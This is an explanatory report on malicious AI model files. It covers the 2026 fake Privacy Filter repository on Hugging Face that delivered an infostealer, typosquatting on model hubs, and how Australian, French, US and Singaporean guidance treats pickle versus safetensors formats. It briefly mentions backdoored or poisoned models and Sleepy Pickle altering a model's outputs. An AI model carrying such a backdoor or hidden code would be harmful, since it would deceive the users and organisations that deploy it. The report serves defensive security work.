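The 2026 case was a criminal operation, but the harm did not come from a model file. On 7 May, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository imitated OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file called start.bat on Windows, or a Python script called loader.py on Linux or a Mac.

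The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. Then it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the malware and installed an infostealer, a program that collects private data and sends it to the attacker. On Linux and Mac computers, the command failed silently.

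The infostealer took screenshots and stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for file servers. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login step.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. Downloading the repository also did no harm unless the user ran the script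 on Windows.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. Five had "GGUF", a model format, in their names. A rule about the format of the weights would not have stopped this attack, because the user ran the malicious code directly.

Besides the 91 models, Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, including some of the clearest cases in their study. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent details of the computer and its running programs to an outside server.

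### Familiar names

The Privacy Filter case is an example of typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes something under a name that people are likely to mistake for a trusted one. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how developers name models, had no example of typosquatting on a model hub to report, but it predicted that such attacks would happen and would be hard to detect. In ordinary software registries, a name that differs slightly from a popular one is a warning sign. But model developers routinely make small changes to a name to show a new size, version or format, so an imitation looks like one more variant.

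Zhao and colleagues also describe "AI Jacking", in which an attacker can register a model or dataset name that a respected organisation has abandoned. People who remember the old owner may trust the new files, and programs and tutorials that still mention the name could send users to the attacker's version. Zhao and colleagues do not attribute any of their 91 models to this method.

### Victims, losses and who is counting

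Very little is known about victims. JFrog concluded that star23's models had harmed some people, because users had reported a dangerous payload to Hugging Face. But those users could have noticed the payload, or seen a scanner's warning, without being harmed. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many computers were infected, and none of the scans or incident reports described here gives a figure for financial losses.

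The number of malicious uploads doesn't show how much harm they did. JFrog's 2026 report compares several attacks on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. In one, eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets such as passwords and access keys. In another, someone published about 80,000 packages that did no direct harm to users. JFrog gives no similar breakdown for the 495 malicious models it reports, so they might include a few serious attacks or none that reached anyone.

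Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, including JFrog, Protect AI, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer. The two main incidents described here are known through the firms that found them. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* shows that Protect AI's database of findings now supports a larger security company's product, although anyone can dispute an entry. The academic work is only partly independent of security companies. Nguyen and colleagues started from Protect AI's list, and Zhao and colleagues built their software partly on free tools from Protect AI and Trail of Bits.

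These companies benefit from making the threat look large, but they have also published facts that make it look smaller. ReversingLabs said the models it found were probably a test, and HiddenLayer questioned the download count that made its discovery newsworthy. The companies' technical descriptions are more reliable than their totals, because other researchers can examine a published payload. Zhao and colleagues released all the malicious files they found, and JFrog's figure of 495 would be more useful with a similar list.

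## What does Australia's Information Security Manual require?

The Information Security Manual has one control on model file formats, ISM-2072, under which organisations should keep AI models in a format that cannot run code. A federal department must consider the control before it puts an AI system into use, but its chief information security officer may accept the risk of not following it. A private company does not have to follow the control unless a law or contract requires its work to comply with the manual.

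### The control and its history

Control ISM-2072 requires model files to be "stored in a non-executable file format that does not allow arbitrary code execution". It appears in the manual's chapter *Guidelines for software development* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate. The Directorate says such a format reduces an application's attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can try to get in. Neither the control nor the paragraph introducing it names a format, so readers of the manual have to work out for themselves that safetensors meets the requirement and pickle does not. Joint guidance from the Directorate and partner agencies abroad explains the attack that the control is meant to prevent.

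The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) introduced the control without the word "non-executable". At that time, the same part of the manual also included a control for developers to address a list of ten risks to language model applications, published by the security organisation OWASP. Three months later the Directorate withdrew the OWASP control and added eleven of its own on AI development, including documentation, training data and access.

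The December edition also added "non-executable" to ISM-2072. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) describes this edit and four others as rewording that did not change the intent of the controls, so the Directorate expected nothing new from organisations that already complied.

The text of ISM-2072 is the same in the manual's September 2026 edition as in the December 2025 edition, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) does not mention it. The September edition was still the latest in early December 2026. The Directorate usually revises the manual every three months, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check for a newer edition.

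A line of codes above the control gives its version and the systems it applies to:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Revision: 1 | The second version, because numbering starts at 0 |
| Updated: Dec-25 | The Directorate last changed the text in December 2025 |
| NC | Non-classified systems, inside or outside government |
| OS | OFFICIAL: Sensitive systems |
| P, S, TS | PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET systems |
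| Essential 8: N/A | The control is not part of the Essential Eight |

The five markings help organisations select controls, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026). They describe the system rather than the model, so a public model with no secrets in it falls under the "S" marking if it runs on a SECRET system. ISM-2072 has all five markings, so it is relevant to both a chatbot on a public website and an intelligence agency's most sensitive network.

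The Essential Eight is the Directorate's short list of basic defences, such as installing security updates and backing up data. Organisations grade themselves against it on a maturity scale. An agency could reach the top grade and still keep all its models in pickle files. The Directorate is replacing the list with ASD Essentials, under which organisations will report on their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. The September 2026 edition of the manual still uses the name Essential Eight.

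### Does "stored" include a file that somebody loads once?

The wording of ISM-2072 leaves several ordinary cases open. The answers given here are interpretations, not official rulings.

Suppose an engineer downloads a pickle file, loads it once, saves the weights as safetensors and deletes the original. On a narrow reading, the control covers only how an application keeps its models, so it doesn't apply to the temporary pickle file. On a wider reading, any model file on disk is in storage, however briefly, so the control does apply.

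The control's wording supports either view, but its purpose favours the wider one. Loading a file once is enough to run hidden code, so converting a malicious file on an ordinary office computer infects that computer, even though the converted file is safe. It is safer to treat the conversion as an exception to the control, carry it out on an isolated machine and keep a record.

The word "stored" also fits this danger poorly in other cases. A pickle file in an old archive breaches the control even if nobody ever opens it. A program that fetches a pickle over the network and loads it straight from memory arguably stores nothing, but it runs the same risk as one that reads the file from disk.

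The control also applies only to "AI models", which arguably leaves out other pickle files, such as the training settings in training_args.bin. To get the full benefit of the control, an organisation would need to apply it to every file that comes with a model, and to loading as well as storage.

### Does the control apply to a bought model?

The Australian Signals Directorate says the part of the manual containing ISM-2072 covers the development of AI applications and AI models. A department that downloads an open model and builds a search tool around it is developing an AI application, so the control applies even though somebody else trained the model. A department that uses a chatbot on a supplier's servers holds no model files, so only the supplier can comply.

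It is harder to say whether the control applies when a department buys a finished program with a model inside and installs it on its own server. The program will load the model file from the department's disk, but the department develops nothing, so on a strict reading the control does not apply. The manual's chapter on system hardening has other controls for AI applications in use. One of them is human approval before an AI application takes a sensitive or high-impact action.

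The Australian Signals Directorate warns that its guidelines are not exhaustive and that each organisation still has to analyse its own risks, so the strict reading doesn't settle what the department should do. If the department found a pickle file in a product it had bought, it would have difficulty justifying a risk analysis that left the file out. It would do better to ask the supplier for the model in another format.

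### Is a format "non-executable" if code needs a switch?

Some loaders refuse to run code from a file unless the user changes a setting, such as `safe_mode` in Keras, `allow_pickle` in NumPy or `weights_only` in PyTorch. A supplier could argue that a format does not "allow" arbitrary code execution if the usual loader blocks it by default.

The stricter reading is more convincing, because the control refers to the format, while these settings belong to the loader. The person who stores a file often cannot choose which program later opens it or what settings that program uses. The settings can also fail, as the Keras flaws of 2025 showed.

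NumPy's .npy files are a harder case, because only those with object arrays contain a pickle. If the control applies to the whole format, every .npy file fails. If it applies to the contents of each file, ordinary arrays pass, but someone has to check each file for object arrays. Applying the control to the whole format is easier to enforce, but an organisation with years of numerical data in .npy files will probably prefer to check each file.

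The word "non-executable" may matter for TensorFlow's SavedModel format. Under the September 2025 wording, somebody could have argued that a graph able to read and write files still can't execute *arbitrary* code. It is harder to call the graph non-executable, because TensorFlow executes its operations. If the Directorate's intent was the same throughout, it probably never meant to permit such files.

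The word "non-executable" alone would have been a weaker test, though. "Executable" often means a program that the operating system can start directly, such as an .exe file on Windows, and a pickle file is not one. The rest of the phrase makes it clear that pickle files fail the test.

It makes more sense to apply the phrase only to formats whose design gives a file a way to run code, and to deal with loader bugs through software updates. Taken literally, the phrase could also rule out any format whose loader has a bug that lets a malformed file run code, and hardly any format would be certain to pass that test.

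### Other controls on the same file

A model in a safe format can still come from an impostor or contain a backdoor. Other controls in the same chapter deal with some of these risks:

| Control | What it asks developers to do | Use for a model file |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2086 | Verify the source and integrity of AI models, structures and weights | Helps to detect a substituted or altered model |
| ISM-2026 | Scan software artefacts for malicious content before importing them | Can find known dangerous content |
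| ISM-2027 | Check a signature or secure hash before importing artefacts | Shows whether the file has changed |
| ISM-2058 | Validate data sources and serialised data before deserialising | Covers loading as well as storage |
| ISM-1796 | Sign files that contain executable content | Covers Python code released with a model |
| ISM-2084 | Document AI models and systems, for example in model cards | Gives developers a place to record the format |

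ISM-2086 matters most for a model that already complies with the format rule. The word "structures" in ISM-2086 presumably refers to a model's architecture. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the control under model poisoning, but checking source and integrity shows only who released the model and whether anyone has changed it since, so a model will pass even if its original trainer added a backdoor.

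ISM-2026 and ISM-2027 apply to "software artefacts". The Directorate defines these broadly enough to include any file that developers use to make software, so the term covers a model file built into an application. Files are checked before they enter the organisation's protected master store of code and components, which the manual calls the authoritative source for software. Under ISM-2027, a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) is acceptable only if it arrives over a secure channel.

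When a model is available only as a pickle, these controls suggest that the engineer should scan and verify the download, convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine, and then import only the converted file. The publisher's signature or hash will not match the converted file, so the organisation needs to produce its own.

Under ISM-2028, developers should test artefacts for known weaknesses with tools that analyse code or software components. These tools have little to examine in a file of numbers, but they are useful for any Python files that come with it. In September 2026 the Directorate added ISM-2154, under which developers pin each dependency to an approved version. If a model counts as a dependency, an application should request one exact version of it from the hub.

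Validation under ISM-2058 is much easier for safetensors files than for pickle files. A program can validate a safetensors file by comparing its header with the size and layout of the data that follows, but to validate a pickle it has to determine whether every function the file calls is harmless. An organisation that keeps a pickle file despite ISM-2072 will therefore find ISM-2058 harder to satisfy. It may also need to sign the file under ISM-1796, because a pickle arguably contains executable content.

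### What federal departments must do

The Directorate's change notes describe each new control, including ISM-2072, as "recommending" something. For federal departments, the obligation comes from the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). A government directive makes the framework binding on them as far as legislation permits, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Entities that must follow the PSPF*.

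Mallesons places the Information Security Manual among the technical manuals that support the framework. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF on a page 2026* (2026) says those manuals set out "additional mandatory requirements". This seems to contradict the word "recommending". The most likely explanation is that departments must work through the manual's controls but need not implement every one. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update*, which dates from an earlier version of the framework, refers to a need to *consider* all of the manual's controls. Home Affairs also tells entities to apply the framework according to their own risks and risk tolerance.

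The framework's 2025 release made clear that this process applies to AI. According to Mallesons, entities must put AI technologies through system authorisation whether they host them or pay someone else to. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) lists new policy on AI training but mentions no change to that rule. A department that only runs a bought model must therefore get the system authorised, even if ISM-2072 does not strictly apply.

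The Australian Signals Directorate divides the process into six steps. Take a department that wants to use an older image-recognition model, which its publisher offers only as a pickle-based PyTorch checkpoint:

1. Staff define the system, including its boundary, its importance to the department and the harm that an attack on it could do.
2. They select controls and record them in an annex to the system's security plan. For ISM-2072, they would explain why they want to depart from it and what they will do instead, such as using a restricted loader on an isolated server. The authorising officer approves the selection.
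3. They put the controls in place and record anything that differs from the plan.
4. An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended and reports the remaining risks.
5. The authorising officer decides whether to accept those risks.
6. Staff monitor the system. A newly discovered flaw in the restricted loader, for example, could lead the officer to reconsider.

At the fifth step, the officer can let the system run, ask for more work or refuse. The officer can also limit what the system does or set an end date. An end date suits this example because the department could use the checkpoint for a few months while its engineers prepare a safetensors version.

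For systems up to SECRET, the authorising officer is the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the control, and its Director-General or a delegate is the authorising officer for TOP SECRET systems. A department therefore cannot accept the risk of a pickle file on a TOP SECRET system without that officer's approval.

The decision must come before the system handles any government data, according to the consultancy Cybernion. An earlier version of the framework, quoted in an Australian National Audit Office audit of the Department of Defence, also directed entities to use only systems that the responsible authority had authorised. A department that installs a model and seeks approval later therefore breaks the policy, even if every file is in safetensors format. Using a pickle file may comply if the risk has been properly accepted.

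The Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can impose stricter requirements by issuing a direction, which the head of each entity must follow. A direction in February 2026 required entities to find and update certain Cisco network systems. Another, in February 2025, banned products, applications and web services from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Mallesons. A similar direction on pickle files would leave a department's security officer far less room to accept the risk.

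Mandatory policy does not guarantee compliance. The security firm Cyble reports that 79% of entities rated their compliance with the technology part of the framework as effective, compared with 92% for the framework overall. These broad ratings do not show how many departments have dealt with model file formats.

### Suppliers, states and private companies

A company that sells an AI service to a department cannot accept the risk on the department's behalf, because the Australian Signals Directorate names the customer's chief information security officer as the authorising officer. A company that uses pickle files must persuade its customer that the risk is acceptable, and may have to do so again for the next customer.

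A contract can turn the manual's recommendations into obligations. Suppliers must implement the relevant parts of the framework if a contract, deed or direction requires it, according to Mallesons, and some government tenders now set the Information Security Manual as a minimum standard. A contract tied to an edition from early 2025 would not include ISM-2072, while one that refers to the current manual would include each new control as the Directorate publishes it.

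State and territory agencies apply the framework to the Commonwealth's classified information under arrangements with the federal government. The Department of Home Affairs says private organisations may also have to sign an agreement before they can access this information. These duties concern protecting that information, so they would not normally affect a model that a state agency runs on a separate system for its own purposes.

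Legislation can also refer to the PSPF without making the manual compulsory. The Australian Government's *Digital ID (Accreditation) Amendment (PSPF and Other Measures) Rules 2025* (2025) concern accredited providers of digital identity services. They define a "protective security framework" as the PSPF, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or an alternative framework. A provider that uses ISO/IEC 27001 apparently has no duty under these rules to follow ISM-2072.

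## What do other cyber security agencies advise about model file formats?

France's cyber security agency advises organisations to use safetensors and forbid pickle. Agencies from Australia and seven other countries recommend safer formats but also accept protective loader settings. American-led and Singaporean guidance from 2024 focuses on inspecting models and assessing suppliers rather than on choosing a format. All of these documents are advisory.

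### France's recommendation R6

ANSSI, France's national cyber security agency, published *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* on 29 April 2024. The guide covers systems built on large language models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, in companies and public bodies. In recommendation R6, ANSSI favours "state-of-the-art security formats, such as safetensor" (meaning safetensors) and says that insecure formats such as pickle "should be forbidden".

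ANSSI prefers formats that strictly separate a model's parameters from its executable code, because some file formats carry a risk of arbitrary code execution. It gives the example of formats with functions for loading serialised objects, which is how pickle works.

A PyTorch checkpoint already separates its numbers from its pickle instructions in a sense, but the loader follows the instructions in order to use the numbers, so the word "strictly" matters. The principle makes more sense if it means that an organisation can load the parameters without running anything the sender wrote, which safetensors allows.

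R6 gives one example of a good format and one of a bad format, so readers must classify the rest themselves. By the agency's reasoning, joblib and dill files would also be bad formats, as would Keras files that contain Python functions. By contrast, Australia's control ISM-2072 sets a general test but names no formats.

ANSSI's R6 makes no exception for scanned pickle files or for those opened with a restricted loader. ANSSI lists R6 among its general recommendations, separate from those that apply only to training, deployment or production. A team that saves half-trained models as pickle files would therefore depart from R6, even if the files never left its own server.

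The guide covers only models that generate text, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital that keeps a scikit-learn model for predicting readmissions in a pickle file. That file could still run hidden code in the same way, so the hospital would be wise to follow R6 anyway.

R6 is not binding. ANSSI offers its recommendations "as is" and tells organisations to have their IT administrators or security managers approve them before use. Elsewhere, the guide warns French public administrations that they must apply a rule from a government circular on cloud hosting. R6 has no such warning, so the guide does not oblige a ministry to stop using pickle. A contract that includes R6 should use the French text, which prevails if it conflicts with the English courtesy translation.

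In recommendation R20, ANSSI advises organisations to protect the integrity of model files and check regularly that nobody has altered them. If an intruder replaced one safetensors file with another, the new file would still comply with R6, and only an integrity check would reveal the change. ANSSI also warns that an untrusted supplier could train a model to react unexpectedly to a particular query, and suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications.

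### How Campus Cyber would carry out R6

Campus Cyber is a French centre that brings together companies, public bodies and researchers. Its working group on AI security turned the agency's recommendations into practical measures in Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026). For R6, it proposes that organisations:

- set up alerts for vulnerabilities in the formats they use
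- keep a list of permitted formats, if they wish
- scan models for formats that are not permitted
- train data scientists to use secure models
- fingerprint their models, so that they can recognise them later.

Campus Cyber treats the list of allowed formats as optional but calls the scan imperative. In practice an organisation needs both, because a scanner can't identify a forbidden format until someone has decided which formats to allow.

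This scan is simpler than the malware scans that hubs run, because it only has to identify a file's format, not judge whether its code is harmful. The false alarms that JFrog found in Hugging Face's pickle scan would not affect an organisation that rejects every pickle file. The scanner still has to look inside each file, because an extension such as .npy can be ambiguous.

The alerts are useful even after an organisation has chosen its formats. In 2025, for example, users of Keras files needed to know that attackers could bypass the loader's `safe_mode` setting.

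For some other recommendations, Campus Cyber's guide offers a weaker fallback. For example, all its contributors had difficulty getting access to GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, and could not afford separate hardware for each phase of a project. The guide therefore suggests alternatives such as renting computing time in the cloud. It gives no fallback for R6. Changing a file format is certainly cheaper than buying processors, but an organisation whose old model exists only as a pickle file would still have to find its own solution.

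### Australia's guidance on AI supply chains

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) in October 2025, a month after ISM-2072. It reissued the guidance on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. These agencies "co-sealed" the guidance, meaning they put their names to it. Their support gives the advice more weight but does not make it a rule in their own countries.

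The guidance is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that only supply training data to an outside developer. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise based on its own risk assessment.

On serialisation attacks, the Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations, "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" An attacker can put malicious code in the serialised model itself, but also in a script that runs after installation, a step that prepares the input or another component. A rule about file formats does not cover code in those other places, as the fake Privacy Filter release showed.

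The Directorate also warns that people continue to upload malicious serialised models to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. It therefore recommends preventing the attack through secure file formats and loading methods, and describes three approaches:

- **Non-executable weight formats.** These hold a model's numbers and have no means of running code. Safetensors fits the description, although the passage does not name it.
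- **Immutable graph formats.** The passage gives no examples. The phrase probably means formats that store the model's calculation as a fixed network of operations.
- **Safe loading flags.** These are settings that restrict what a loader will do. The example given is "weight-only", which presumably refers to PyTorch's `weights_only` setting.

The second approach needs care, because an immutable graph may still contain a harmful operation. If an attacker publishes a TensorFlow model with an added operation that overwrites a file, making the graph immutable afterwards leaves that operation in place. Immutability protects a good model from later changes, but the recipient still has to find out what the graph does.

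The third approach makes the guidance looser than R6 or ISM-2072, because an organisation can keep a model in a pickle-based checkpoint, load it with `weights_only` turned on and still follow the advice. The passage probably doesn't require both a safe format and a safe flag, since a flag that blocks pickle's dangerous functions has no effect on a file in safetensors format.

The Australian Signals Directorate thus accepts the use of a loading flag in its guidance, though its own manual probably rules this out. This may be because the two documents have different purposes. ISM-2072 governs how an organisation stores its models, while the guidance lists a range of measures for readers who may have no control over the format a supplier chose. A federal department that relies on a loading flag would probably still need an exception to ISM-2072.

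The Directorate thinks these methods rarely have significant disadvantages compared with ordinary serialisation and advises organisations to "use them where possible". This judgement is fair for most popular language models, because their publishers already offer safetensors files. It is less true for a research group whose checkpoints contain custom objects, because the group would have to rewrite the code that saves and restores them. The words "where possible" allow for such cases, but also for organisations that don't want to do the work.

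### What the 2026 edition added

The Australian Signals Directorate's change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing performance. It does not list the passage on file formats, which is identical in both editions. The seven partner agencies therefore put their names to Australia's original text on formats, including the part about loading flags.

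The new section on quarantining data advises organisations to keep external datasets on isolated systems, test them automatically and move them to internal systems only after the tests. The same routine would suit a downloaded model that is available only as a pickle file.

The agencies recommend testing a model's performance repeatedly throughout its life. Comparing its answers with expected results can reveal poisoning or a gradual decline in quality. But testers have to load the model first, which would run any code hidden in a pickle file, so they need to use an isolated computer if the format is unsafe.

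Some changes are visible only from comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate began advising organisations to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved. It also told them to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system, which it had mentioned only as an emerging idea in 2025. Both measures can help an organisation find the pickle files among its models, though neither makes those files safe.

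The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on scanners became more cautious. In 2025 the agency wrote that scanners for malware hidden in a model's weights had "proven effective against certain types" of hiding. The 2026 edition drops that statement and tells users to judge a tool's reputation and effectiveness themselves. The change was sensible, given scanners' record of false alarms and missed files.

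The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, which announces the new edition, says that the risks and measures should inform the questions and requirements that organisations put to vendors. A buyer might ask which format each model uses, whether the product ever loads a pickle file and which loader settings it applies. A vendor that promises to "follow the joint guidance" could still deliver a pickle file with a safe loading flag, so a buyer who wants no pickle files has to say so in the contract.

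New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, released the guidance on its page *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which presents the measures as parts of "a defence-in-depth strategy", meaning several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. A loading flag makes more sense as one of these layers than as a substitute for a safe format.

### The American-led guidance of 2024

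The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the French guide appeared. It wrote the document with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The NSA (2024) said in a press release that it intended the guidance for owners of National Security Systems, which include the US government's classified networks, and for companies that supply the military. The document itself addresses a wider group of organisations, those that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems somebody else developed. It does not apply to an organisation that only uses a chatbot on another company's servers.

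*Deploying AI Systems Securely* mentions safetensors in a list of measures for confirming where a file came from and whether it has changed. It gives a bracketed example, "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality", and cites Hugging Face's software repository for the format, so the agencies clearly meant safetensors files. But they did not compare safetensors with pickle or advise anyone to switch, so it would be wrong to cite this sentence as an American endorsement of the format. An organisation could encrypt a pickle file in the same way, and the file would be just as dangerous after decryption.

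The agencies reason that "Models are software" and may therefore contain malicious code, so their main defence is inspection. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to examine a new model in a secure development zone before running it on their normal network, and to use scanners made for AI models "if and when available". The model should then run in a hardened container or virtual machine, which limits what it can reach. Organisations should also keep a hash and an encrypted copy of every release, so that they can return to a version they trust.

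This approach covers dangers that a format rule does not, such as a flaw in the software that reads a safetensors file. But it takes skilled work for every model and depends on the inspectors noticing what is wrong. Isolation also does not stop an attack like Sleepy Pickle from changing a model's answers.

The French and American-led approaches work well together, because the secure zone is a suitable place to convert a pickle file to safetensors.

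The NSA and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom put their names to both this document and the joint guidance of March 2026. In two years, these five agencies went from mentioning safetensors in an example about encryption to recommending secure formats in general. CISA and the FBI did not co-seal the 2026 guidance.

### Singapore and other Asian countries

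The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) addresses "system owners", the organisations responsible for an AI system. The agency says the guidelines are not mandatory but strongly encourages owners to consider them.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's guideline on supply chains does not name a file format. It gives one example of a dangerous model, in which an attacker encodes malware in the model's parameters and later extracts it onto a user's machine. Changing the file format would not remove such malware. The agency advises owners to assess their suppliers and consider checking code, consulting vulnerability databases and using software bills of materials.

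The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore chose not to prescribe controls because AI systems vary so much. For practical measures, it refers system owners to a separate companion guide that it prepared with AI and security practitioners. *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) describes the companion guide as a community resource that is also "not prescriptive". Singapore's position on formats became clearer in March 2026, when the agency co-sealed the joint guidance and so endorsed its advice to use secure formats where possible.

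South Korea's National Intelligence Service and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office endorsed the same advice by co-sealing it. The partners do not include France's ANSSI or the agencies of Germany, India and China.

### One checkpoint under different advice

Suppose a company wants to use a language model that its publisher offers only as a pickle-based PyTorch checkpoint. The company's engineers plan to load it with `weights_only` turned on.

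Under R6, the engineers should not use the file in that form. The joint guidance allows the plan, but they should also verify the file and test the model. Under the American-led guidance, they would inspect and scan the checkpoint in an isolated zone before deciding whether to deploy it. In Singapore, the company would assess the risk, choose its own measures and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

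A company that works in several of these countries can avoid most of the differences in advice by converting the checkpoint to safetensors on an isolated computer. This would satisfy both the French recommendation and the looser advice on formats, so the company could use one procedure everywhere. It would still need the integrity checks that ANSSI and the other agencies recommend.

| Agency or body | Date | Formats named | Strength of wording | Addressee |
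|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and six partners | April 2024 | Safetensors, only as an example of files to encrypt | Best practices to adapt to each case | Organisations running AI systems that others developed |
| ANSSI | April 2024 | Safetensors to use, pickle to avoid | Pickle "should be forbidden", as a recommendation | Public and private bodies using generative AI |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | October 2024 | None in the supply-chain guideline | Not mandatory, but strongly encouraged | Owners of AI systems |
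| Australian Signals Directorate | October 2025 | None; describes safe formats and loading flags | "Use them where possible" | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
| Australian Signals Directorate and seven partners | March 2026 | None; same text as in 2025 | "Use them where possible" | Organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI |
| Campus Cyber | 2026 | None in its measures for R6 | Scan for forbidden formats is imperative, list of permitted formats is optional | Security and IT managers, administrators, data scientists and users |

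## What do American and European standards and laws require?

The main American standards and European laws set broad duties, such as checking outside components, resisting tampering and limiting the ways an attacker could get into a system. They do not forbid pickle or require safetensors. Some of the duties could be read as ruling out pickle, but a supplier could usually argue for keeping it.

### A low-priority suggestion from NIST

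The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards and guidelines for the US government's computer systems. In July 2024 it published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), which adds advice on AI to NIST's general framework for secure software development. In it, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers consider "secure model serialization mechanisms" that reduce or eliminate ways of introducing malicious content.

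The American and European standards and laws do not name a file format. Safetensors would eliminate the opportunity to put instructions in the file, while a pickle file opened with a restricted loader would only reduce it. Both seem to fit the wording of the requirements.

Booth and colleagues label the suggestion a "consideration", which is weaker than a recommendation, and it belongs to a task with low priority. Inspecting models ranks higher:

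| Item | What developers should do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PW.6.1, C1 | Consider secure ways of serialising models | Low |
| PS.2.1, R1 | Provide hashes or digital signatures for models | Medium |
| PW.4.4, R1 | Verify the integrity, origin and security of acquired models | High |
| PW.4.4, R2 | Scan and test acquired models for malicious content before use | High |
| PW.7.2, R1 | Scan all models for malware, backdoors and other problems | High |

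The low priority is odd, because the same document warns that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, which could allow "undetectable execution of arbitrary code". If inspection can miss hidden code, using a format that cannot contain it should matter more. The ranking may only reflect how the document is organised, since it assigns priorities to whole tasks and puts serialisation under a general task about compilers and build tools.

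SP 800-218A is a guideline for federal agencies, and other organisations may use it voluntarily. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve. Agencies can adapt or omit items according to their own risks, since NIST describes the document as a starting point and "not a checklist". It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems, so it is of little use to an agency that only runs a finished product.

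A buyer can still make the suggestion binding through a contract. Booth and colleagues describe agreements that specify who is responsible for each practice and how they will show that they have complied. An agency could use such an agreement to require safetensors by name.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to SP 800-218A. The Defense Department still refers its staff to the guideline, and NIST is using it to develop new controls for AI.

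### NIST's unfinished controls for AI

Federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to one kind of system. NIST is preparing a series of AI overlays, originally called COSAiS.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. It uses two examples, a system that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. Its proposed controls include SI-10(05), "Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats", but the outline does not name a model file format.

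Under SP 800-53, each organisation specifies its own approved formats, so an agency could list "safetensors". But the outline gives only the control's title, with no advice on applying it to models. The control also concerns information inputs, which in NIST's two examples would most naturally mean sensor readings and CVs, so an agency would have to decide that a model file is an input too.

Other controls in the outline would help an agency find pickle files without forbidding them. NIST proposes that a system's approved configuration cover its models, which would give staff a place to record each file's format. It also proposes scanning for vulnerabilities when a system goes into use and after any significant change to the model.

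The outline links each control to attacks in AI 100-2 E2025, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists the taxonomy's class for supply-chain attacks, NISTAML.05, beside a control on threat modelling. A developer who follows that control should consider how an attacker could tamper with a model before it arrives, and one obvious way is through a pickle file. The taxonomy only classifies attacks and describes defences, so it does not require anyone to change file formats.

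NIST planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. However, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft later than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project COSIS that day because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their original titles, so a search for the latest draft should cover both the old and new names.

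A later volume will cover controls for AI developers. A rule on serialisation would belong there, because developers decide how to save a model.

### The US Defense Department

The second version of the Defense Department's guide to managing cyber security risk in AI is dated 14 July 2025. The guide applies to all AI systems operated by the department or by contractors on its behalf (DoD, 2025). It does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, but organisations should use it in their annual reviews of security controls.

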